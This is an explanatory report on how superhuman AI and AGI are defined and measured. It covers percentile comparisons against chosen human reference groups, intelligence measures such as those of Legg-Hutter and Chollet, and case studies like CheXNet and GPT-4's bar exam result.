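# Defining superhuman AI by percentile performance, and the role of energy in the definition

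## What people mean by superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is a loose term for an artificial intelligence system that performs one or more tasks better than people do. Companies, safety researchers and forecasters all use the term, but often with different comparisons in mind. Some mean that a system beats an ordinary adult, others that it beats every living expert. To make the claim testable, one would choose a group of people and a set of tasks, test both the people and the system, and count how many of the people the system outscores. This test does not limit what the system may spend on its answers. Some people want the definition to include cost, particularly the cost of energy, because a machine that outperforms everybody at ruinous expense may change the economy very little. Others would keep capability and cost separate.

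### Two cases

Chess is the easy case because players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. If a win counts one point and a draw half a point, the stronger player should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where d is the gap. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76% of the available points. In December 2026 the top-rated person, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Testers put Stockfish, the strongest chess program, at about 3650. At those ratings, Carlsen would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

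Chess programs' ratings are hard to compare with people's, because programs earn them against other programs and nobody has properly linked the two scales. Games between programs and people are better evidence, and they are just as lopsided. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that a program beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 in a series of fast online games, even though the program started each game without one of its knights.

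When a chess program plays with a large enough handicap, its results against people can depend on the time limit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives figures for the program playing without a rook, a heavier loss than a knight. With three minutes a side and two extra seconds per move, it performed at a rating of 2909, above any living player. With ninety minutes a side and thirty extra seconds per move, it performed at 2321, well short of a grandmaster. The opponents differed between the two tests, but the developers explain the gap by saying that people play much better when they have time to think. So a program with a handicap can be "better than the best human" at one speed but not at another, although a modern program with all its pieces wins at both.

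Reading chest X-rays is a less settled case. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes how to detect pneumonia with a neural network (a program containing many numbers that are adjusted until it does well on examples). The team trained the network on most of a collection of 112,120 X-rays. Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, labelled 420 test images. The team scored each radiologist against the majority view of the other three, and scored the network against the majority views of groups of three radiologists.

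The first version of the paper plotted how many pneumonia cases CheXNet could catch at each rate of false alarms. All four radiologists fell below that curve, so CheXNet did better than any of them on this measure. A later version used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a reader catches with the share of the reader's alarms that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442. CheXNet therefore beat three of the four, and the margins of error around the top two scores overlapped. Rajpurkar and colleagues also thought that their test underestimated the radiologists, who saw no patient histories and only frontal images, because up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a view from the side.

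People can agree on the facts about CheXNet, a system that reads chest X-rays, and still disagree about whether it was superhuman. It would surely have outscored nearly everyone on Earth, because hardly anyone can read a chest X-ray, though nobody ran that test. It did outscore most of the four specialists it was compared with, but four people are a small sample of a profession, and whether it outscored the best of them depends on the measure.

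### Four senses of the word

The weakest common meaning of "superhuman" is "better than most people". *Superhuman?*, an essay the management scholar Ethan Mollick published on One Useful Thing when GPT-4 was a leading model, defines the word as "better than most humans, or even most experts". One of its examples is a study in which GPT-4 helped people rethink a distressing situation better than 85% of human advisers did. A system's percentile is the percentage of a stated group of people who score below it on a task, so GPT-4 was at the 85th percentile of those advisers.

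A percentile means little without a stated comparison group. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. A re-analysis that the essay cites put it at the 69th percentile of everyone who sits the exam and the 48th of those who pass, slightly below the median new lawyer.

"Better than most experts" is a harder standard. One Useful Thing has a tier close to it, for systems that beat the average expert at one well-defined, demanding task but still lose to the best people. In the essay's medical example, actors playing patients exchanged text messages with either one of 20 primary care doctors or a Google medical model. The doctors who judged the conversations preferred the model on 28 of 32 measures and rated the two equal on the other four. However, a system that beats the average expert doesn't necessarily beat most experts.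 If a few doctors do very badly, they lower the average, and a system can exceed it while losing to more than half of the doctors.

Chess programs are superhuman in the sense of "better than every person". This definition still needs to specify whether the comparison includes the dead, the retired, and people at their past best. Carlsen's rating reached 2882 in 2014, so a program with a true strength of 2850 would be better than anyone is today but would have been second best then. Stockfish is so far ahead that it is superhuman either way, but for a system near the top of the human range, as CheXNet was, the choice could determine whether it counts as superhuman.

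The most demanding sense compares a system with many experts at once. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre defines full AGI as top expert performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. He notes that no single human meets this standard and describes it as what "large collections of top human experts would have if combined". He calls anything beyond that superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which helped popularize the term, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom does not quantify "greatly" or "virtually all".

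### The term AGI

Much of the argument about superhuman systems uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The phrase goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes his definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take over in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud was writing about weapons and the balance of power, and few AI researchers took notice.

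The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on through a book about machines with broad abilities, as opposed to programs that did one thing, such as playing chess. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for the book in the early 2000s, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term. The book came out under that title in 2007.

Gubrud had based his definition on the brain, but OpenAI's 2018 charter based its definition on jobs, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. Some later definitions don't compare AI with people at all. METR lists one that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits and another that sets it at 10% growth in the world economy. METR itself uses AGI to mean a system that can take over almost all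 work that isn't physical and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects lasting months. Legg helped write a 2023 scale of AGI levels whose highest level, "Superhuman", means outperforming all skilled humans.

AGI can mean anything from a competent all-rounder to a system that no person can match. Aguirre calls a general-purpose system at average human level weak AGI and reserves full AGI for systems at the level of top experts. Unless a source defines it otherwise, AGI in this report has the weaker sense of a system that performs at about the human median on most cognitive tasks. Such a system would draft a letter, plan a journey or work through a tax form about as well as a typical adult. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a system that outperforms all people, or large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. For example, a whole research institute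 could not match its work in the institute's own field.

### Strength, breadth and cost

Anyone who calls a system superhuman should say how strong it is, how broad its abilities are, and what resources it uses. The four senses above deal only with strength. They leave out breadth, so a chess program passes the test of beating every person even though it can do nothing but play chess.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI mainly by breadth. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He does not specify which humans or how many tasks, which someone would need to know to check whether a given system qualifies. He may not need that precision for his own purpose, because he is asking when AI becomes dangerous, and he argues that a system could be a major threat without surpassing people at everything.

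To check it, one needs a task battery: a fixed set of tasks on which people and systems both take the test. A small one might consist of a bar exam, a pile of X-rays and fifty mazes. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates a task from its instances. Finding a way through a maze is a task, and each particular maze is an instance, with its own size and layout. The usual practice is to run the system on a sample of N instances and take the mean,

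Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ_N) / N,

where each ψ is the system's average result on one instance, for example how often it solves that maze.

A mean score can hide important differences in reliability. Burden asks whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have been good at chess if it had then lost to an amateur. A program that wins 90 games in 100 and loses the other ten to grandmasters has the same mean as one that loses the other ten to beginners, but nobody would trust the two equally. Burden would rather measure something like the largest maze a system can reliably solve, which helps predict how it will do on a new maze. Evaluation is harder for general-purpose systems because their tasks vary in many ways, and each additional way multiplies the number of tests needed for the same coverage.

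Cost is separate from both strength and breadth. A system may beat the best specialist at a price nobody would pay, or do slightly better than the average person for a fraction of a cent. OpenAI's o3 model beat the average person on a set of visual puzzles, but at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. Bengio leaves cost out of his definition of superhuman but includes it when he turns to forecasting. The first statement in his poll of experts is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman system "at a cost affordable to a midsize company".

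Training produces a model by adjusting its numbers over a huge body of examples, and inference is running the finished model to do a task. The Stanford team trained CheXNet once, and each X-ray reading after that was inference. Aguirre puts the training of models such as GPT-4 at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. He estimates that inference at the speed people handle text takes very roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. At the lower training figure, training one model takes as much computation as running it at human speed for about 30 to 300 years.

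Ranges this wide are easiest to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aguirre estimates that models that reason at length before they answer can need hundreds or thousands of times more computation per second than basic inference requires to keep pace with a person, which is two to three orders of magnitude or more.

All this computation runs on electricity. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses, measured in joules (one watt for one second) or kilowatt-hours (1,000 watts for one hour). A machine that draws less power can still use more energy if it runs for longer. A computer that draws 1,000 watts and answers a question in ten seconds uses 10,000 joules, while one that draws 100 watts but takes five minutes uses 30,000.

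## Why general intelligence has no agreed definition

Forecasts of superhuman AI nearly always use people as the benchmark because researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. With an agreed definition, forecasters could take the simpler approach of measuring a machine's intelligence directly and stating how much a superhuman system needs. When Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for a definition in the 2000s, they surveyed some 70 existing ones, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

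An IQ score ranks a person against a comparison group. Testers scale the scores to an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 115 means a person did better than about 84% of the group. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter argued that such a scale would not suit machines. Some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Each new generation would also change the comparison group, so a machine's score could fall even if the machine stayed the same. They wanted an absolute scale that would work for a person, a rat or a program.

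### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter began by informally defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

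An agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.

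K measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a very short program can print it, so its K is small. Most random strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. Every extra bit of program halves the weight of an environment, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as IQ tests already do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. An answer of 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

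Suppose there are only two environments, chess and a button game. In the button game, the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it presses the opposite of its last choice. Suppose also that a perfect player earns a total reward of 1 in either environment, and that the shortest program is 3 bits long for the button game and 10 bits for chess, though real programs would be far longer. The button game then has a weight of 1/8, or 0.125, and chess has a weight of 1/1024, or about 0.001.

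- A chess program that wins every game but presses "up" forever scores 0.125 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.
- A simple learner that soon discovers the trick of alternating, and collects 0.8, but loses every game of chess scores 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.1.

The learner comes out about a hundred times more intelligent. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for the same reason, because Deep Blue excels at one complex task, chess, but fails to exploit even trivial patterns in other tasks.

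However, this ranking depends on the language used to write the programs, which is defined by a computer that Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If a reference machine had the rules of chess built in, so that the chess environment needed only 2 bits, the environment's weight would rise to 0.25. The chess program would then score 0.25, and the learner, still at 0.1, would drop to second place. Changing the reference machine can alter K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a few bits can be enough to reverse the order. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this effect but expect it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, at least among simple reference machines. They had no satisfying way to choose a reference machine.

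A worse difficulty is that nobody can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those keep running, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this limit, known as the halting problem. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be sound even if no test fully captures it. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, even though a sequence can pass every test for randomness and still contain one.

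Researchers could try to approximate the measure by running an agent in a large sample of environments. They could also replace K with a quantity that includes how long the environment's program runs, which would make it computable. That change would count the environment's computation but not the agent's.

Even with a good approximation of a machine's score, or the exact score, a forecaster might be unable to tell whether the machine was superhuman, because nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

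The formula has no penalty for computation, time or energy. Legg and Hutter left these out deliberately, arguing that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them, so the definition need not mention them. If they can be avoided, and somebody invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

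The rat example is a good argument about how we use the word "intelligent". The claim that resource limits are superfluous is weaker, because those limits don't affect all real machines equally. Two systems could earn the same score while one used a thousand times as much energy as the other, and that difference would matter to anyone predicting which of them will change the economy. Legg and Hutter called getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of the field, but they treated that ratio as separate from intelligence itself.

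### Intelligence as efficient learning

Efficiency is at the centre of the definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts from the observation that developers can buy skill. They can write the necessary knowledge into a program or train it on unlimited examples, and the program may then do very well at the task without being able to cope with anything new. For Chollet, skill is only what intelligence produces. Intelligence itself is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since. For a single task, his formula comes down to

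skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of a solution that the system contains before it begins to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning, so repeating what it has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when success in the final test requires a program quite different from the simplest one that would have succeeded in training. The full formula also weights tasks by how much the tester values them and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

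If two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 at an unfamiliar game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5, their scores depend on how much experience they need. The quick learner needs 0.1 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, while the slow learner needs 0.4 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. They play equally well, but the quick learner counts as two and a half times as intelligent. If developers built the whole solution into a third program, it would have almost nothing left to generalise, so it would score close to 0 however well it played.

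Chollet counts only efficiency in the use of information here. He leaves out the computation needed to learn a skill, the computation needed to use it, time, energy, and the risks of gaining experience. He invites others to write definitions that include them, and remarks that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy efficiency. That seems reasonable for an animal, which uses energy and faces danger to gain experience. The proxy is less reliable for a computer, which might learn a great deal from three examples but use a lot of energy testing millions of possible explanations. The puzzles that o3 solved at a cost of thousands of dollars each came from a test Chollet based on this definition.

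Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on shortest-program length, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He presents it as a guide for designing tests and says that other definitions may be equally valid. Probably the fairest short verdict on his proposal is in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about it in which one speaker doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

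Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter that intelligence can be measured on an absolute scale. He compares general intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so we can speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person could not function on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest route. They handle mazes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because we can measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and the range relevant to people is the only one we currently know how to assess.

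### A score built from human tests

For over a century, psychologists have classified human mental abilities by giving many people many different tests and grouping the tests whose scores rise and fall together. The best-supported classification of this kind, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, has general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues used this theory to score AI systems. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult, which is a higher standard than the median adult.

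The scheme tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Two OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
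| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are more than a year old. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same two totals on the website for their definition, and do not appear to have published an official score for any later model. Newer systems may well score higher.

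GPT-5 has what Hendrycks and colleagues call a jagged profile, meaning it is far better than most people at some things and much worse at others. It earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, an ability a tester might check by asking it to summarise the ending of a story it read the day before. Developers can partly make up for this weakness by letting a model read a very large amount of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

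The total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage were worth 28% and the other nine abilities 8% each, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 46%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. Google DeepMind has since drawn up its own list of ten cognitive faculties, so the choice of abilities is also open to argument.

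Legg and Hutter raised a more basic objection in 2007 to an earlier plan to give machines human intelligence tests. A short puzzle is informative about a person because people who solve it tend to be good at other things too. Psychologists established that link by testing people, so it may not hold for computers. A computer with special-purpose routines for continuing number sequences and matching shapes might earn a respectable IQ while being "next to useless" at anything else.

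Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. Their scheme describes tasks instead of fixing a list of questions, so examiners can reword questions or write new ones to catch a model that has merely trained on the old ones. They also cite Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the computation spent on training. This makes it less likely that the tests measure only separate tricks. Still, GPT-5 gets perfect marks in mathematics but cannot form new memories, a combination that would indicate a neurological disorder in a person. A high score in one part of the battery therefore doesn't support the same predictions about the other parts as it would for a person.

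### The case against comparing machines with people

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that comparing AI with humans misdirects the field. People seem general, they say, only because we don't notice what we cannot do. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, such as moving around and recognising things, and we came to regard those skills as general intelligence. They argue that we call Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, and that he is not good at it at all compared with a good chess program.

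The heads of two AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, objected that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The paper sets three requirements for a definition of general intelligence. The definition must describe something achievable, it must use the word "general" consistently, and there must be a way to measure progress towards it. The paper rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, because if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task shrinks towards zero. It rejects Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, because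 both use "general" for a merely human range of abilities. It also rejects OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because testers would have to keep adding new tasks forever.

The energy argument does limited damage to Legg and Hutter's definition, because simple environments carry most of the weight in it. An agent could put most of its effort into those and lose little by neglecting the rest. The argument is a stronger objection to the goal of building one system that excels at everything. The complaint about consistency is mostly about the term Hendrycks and colleagues chose. If they had called their target "human-level breadth", the complaint would disappear and every score in their table would stay the same.

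Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. Their definition improves on many human-based ones by giving credit for valuable abilities that no person has. But it still requires a comparison with people, and someone has to decide which tasks are important.

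### Who picks the tasks

The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Aguilera Briones tests the typical claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checks it against five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests and efficient learning. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The paper also includes a sixth position, that the term is too empty for a yes-or-no answer.

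According to Aguilera Briones, a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Whoever makes the claim can therefore pick tasks on which the system already wins. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and says that others still need to try the method. But the main point hardly depends on the scoring, because the wording of the claim shows that these choices are missing.

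In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But sceptics can also choose which tasks count. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of raising the standard by appealing to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

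Contracts can depend on how general intelligence is defined. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until OpenAI reached AGI, and the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement that it had. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how the panel would decide. People once saw chess as a symbol of thinking itself, but it mattered much less to the debate after Deep Blue won.

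### An imperfect yardstick

Comparison with people is still useful, even though a human yardstick is arbitrary in places. Once somebody has written down the people, the tasks and the conditions, others can repeat the test and dispute particular results. Hendrycks and colleagues intend their scheme to let anyone grade a system and publish a score, so that readers can judge whether the grading was fair. A person who doubts GPT-5's zero for long-term memory can tell it a story today and ask about it tomorrow, a kind of check that a Legg–Hutter score doesn't allow.

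Legg and Hutter themselves now use people as the reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote on what might follow human-level AI, keeps the Legg–Hutter score as theoretical background but does not apply it literally. It defines AGI by comparison with the median person and ASI by comparison with large groups of experts.

Human performance is an awkward standard for ASI because it changes. People become more capable as their tools improve, and in principle they could match an ASI at anything by first building one of their own. Genewein and colleagues therefore tie the comparison to a fixed date. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. No one will run this comparison at full scale, but the fixed date keeps the standard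 from rising as tools improve.

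## Better than which people: percentiles and the reference population

The same score on a task can put a system at the 98th percentile of one group of people and the 25th of another. The group used for comparison is called the reference population. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that theoretical definitions should leave out "human-level intelligence", because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that there is no definite human level. That objection is reasonable when the phrase is used alone, but it applies much less to "better than 90% of practising radiologists", which specifies the group. Someone still has to choose the right group and test enough of its members.

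### The Levels of AGI ladder

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the scale that Shane Legg helped to write, sort systems into six levels of performance:

| Level | Name | Standard | Examples that do one kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1 | Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
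| 2 | Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3 | Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4 | Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5 | Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The same levels apply to general systems, and a general system at level 5 is an ASI. A general system's level depends on what it can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Its level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though Morris and colleagues do not specify what share counts as "most". In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 because these systems reached level 2 on some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not on most.

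Morris and colleagues first called level 4 "Virtuoso" and later renamed it "Exceptional", which they thought described it better. The standard did not change, so "Virtuoso AGI" in an older forecast means the same as "Exceptional AGI" in a newer one.

The top two levels are further apart than they look. If a million people play a game seriously, a level 4 system at the 99th percentile may still be weaker than 10,000 of them, while a level 5 system is stronger than all of them. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue at level 4 even though it beat the world champion. They call their placings approximate, but this one is easy to defend. Winning one match against one champion is much weaker evidence of being better than everyone than Stockfish's lead of hundreds of rating points over the best human players.

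### Skilled adults or a cross-section of adults

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this rule, a system could reach a very high percentile on any specialised task just by beating people who cannot do it at all.

Suppose that 2% of adults can program, and that a system writes better programs than everyone who can't and a quarter of those who can. Its percentile among all adults is

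98% + (0.25 × 2%) = 98.5%,

which would make it an Expert. Among programmers it is at the 25th percentile, which is not even Competent. In general, if a share s of the population has the skill and the system outperforms a share q of those people, it outperforms (1 − s) + s × q of the whole population. When s is small, the result is close to 100% whatever q is, so the percentile says almost nothing about how good the system is.

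To apply the rule, somebody has to decide how much skill a person needs to be included in the comparison. If "programmers" includes everyone who once took a course, the system in the example will rank much higher than if it includes only people who program for a living. Morris and colleagues do not apply the rule consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as an Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general. It might rank lower among adults who can draw.

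Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Levels of AGI, proposes a different group. The researchers would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want a wide sample to cover the full range of human ability, and they require the schooling because real-world tasks call on knowledge that people usually develop through formal education. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, they would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

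This sample suits abilities that nearly all adults have, such as remembering a list or following a conversation. It is much less useful for professional work. A few hundred high-school graduates might not include any radiologists, so a system could reach the 99th percentile at reading X-rays without being fit to work in a hospital. For economic questions, skilled adults are the better comparison because they would otherwise do the work.

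### GPT-4's bar exam, group by group

OpenAI's March 2023 claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam shows how far the choice of group can move a result. The score was 298 out of 400. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took the score as given and worked out its percentile in several groups:

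| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who sat the exam in February | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| People who sat it in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July figures come from charts that Illinois used to publish for a similar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so a score of 298 ranked much higher in February.

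Martínez had to estimate the spread of scores for the other two groups. First-time candidates average about 287.6, and he assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, which puts 62% of them below GPT-4. About 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. So out of every 100 first-time candidates, 69 pass, and 62 − 31 = 31 of those score below GPT-4. This puts GPT-4 at about the 45th percentile of those who passed (31/69). Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, and One Useful Thing repeated that figure, but his tables and the arithmetic support the 45th.

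None of these groups is wrong in itself. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez favours comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare it with actual lawyers. The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, readers of "the top 10% of test takers" will probably not picture a group made up mostly of people who have already failed. On the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple choice is, 85% of the people who passed outscored GPT-4.

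The essay marks are also doubtful. Martínez points out that the graders were lawyers with no training in marking the bar exam, and that they did not report using the official marking guide. He also reran the multiple-choice part with different instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he gave it worked examples and told it what kind of exam it was taking. The change in instructions moved GPT-4 from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among people who passed.

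### How good are the human scores?

The bar exam has thousands of motivated candidates, but developers of AI tests often have much less data on human performance. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score. Another 28 gave one without stating how many people had taken the test, and only one report mentioned a time limit.

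Kang and colleagues then gave 960 such questions to 153 people and 20 models. In the hardest condition, people saw each image for 80 milliseconds, read the question only afterwards, and got 66.9% right. In the easiest, they read the question first, looked at the image for as long as they liked, and got 81.0% right. Thirteen of the 20 models scored above 66.9%, and six scored above 81.0%.

Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard because it is closest to how developers test models, but they warn that it does not show the best that people can do. Their participants could not zoom in. On V*, a test that often depends on small details in large pictures, people in this condition scored 60.6%, while the test's creators had published a human score of 98.95%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and offered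 fewer answers to choose from. But fewer choices should have made the questions easier, so the viewing conditions probably explain much of the gap. A model that scored 80% would look superhuman if compared with the first score, but would fall well short of the second.

How people are recruited can affect their scores as much as viewing conditions do. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares models with people at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Native English speakers hired online scored 68.5% if they claimed expertise in the language and 69.0% if they didn't. A local group of student experts scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The paper suggests that the hiring platform had not made clear what "expertise" meant, and notes that people hired online may not pay attention. The rule about skilled adults is therefore better applied by testing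 people for the skill than by asking whether they have it.

Testers also have to decide what help the people in the comparison may use. GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text before its bar exam, and Martínez compares this to taking the exam open-book, which human candidates may not do. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the system. Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. They would probably judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person whose car has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

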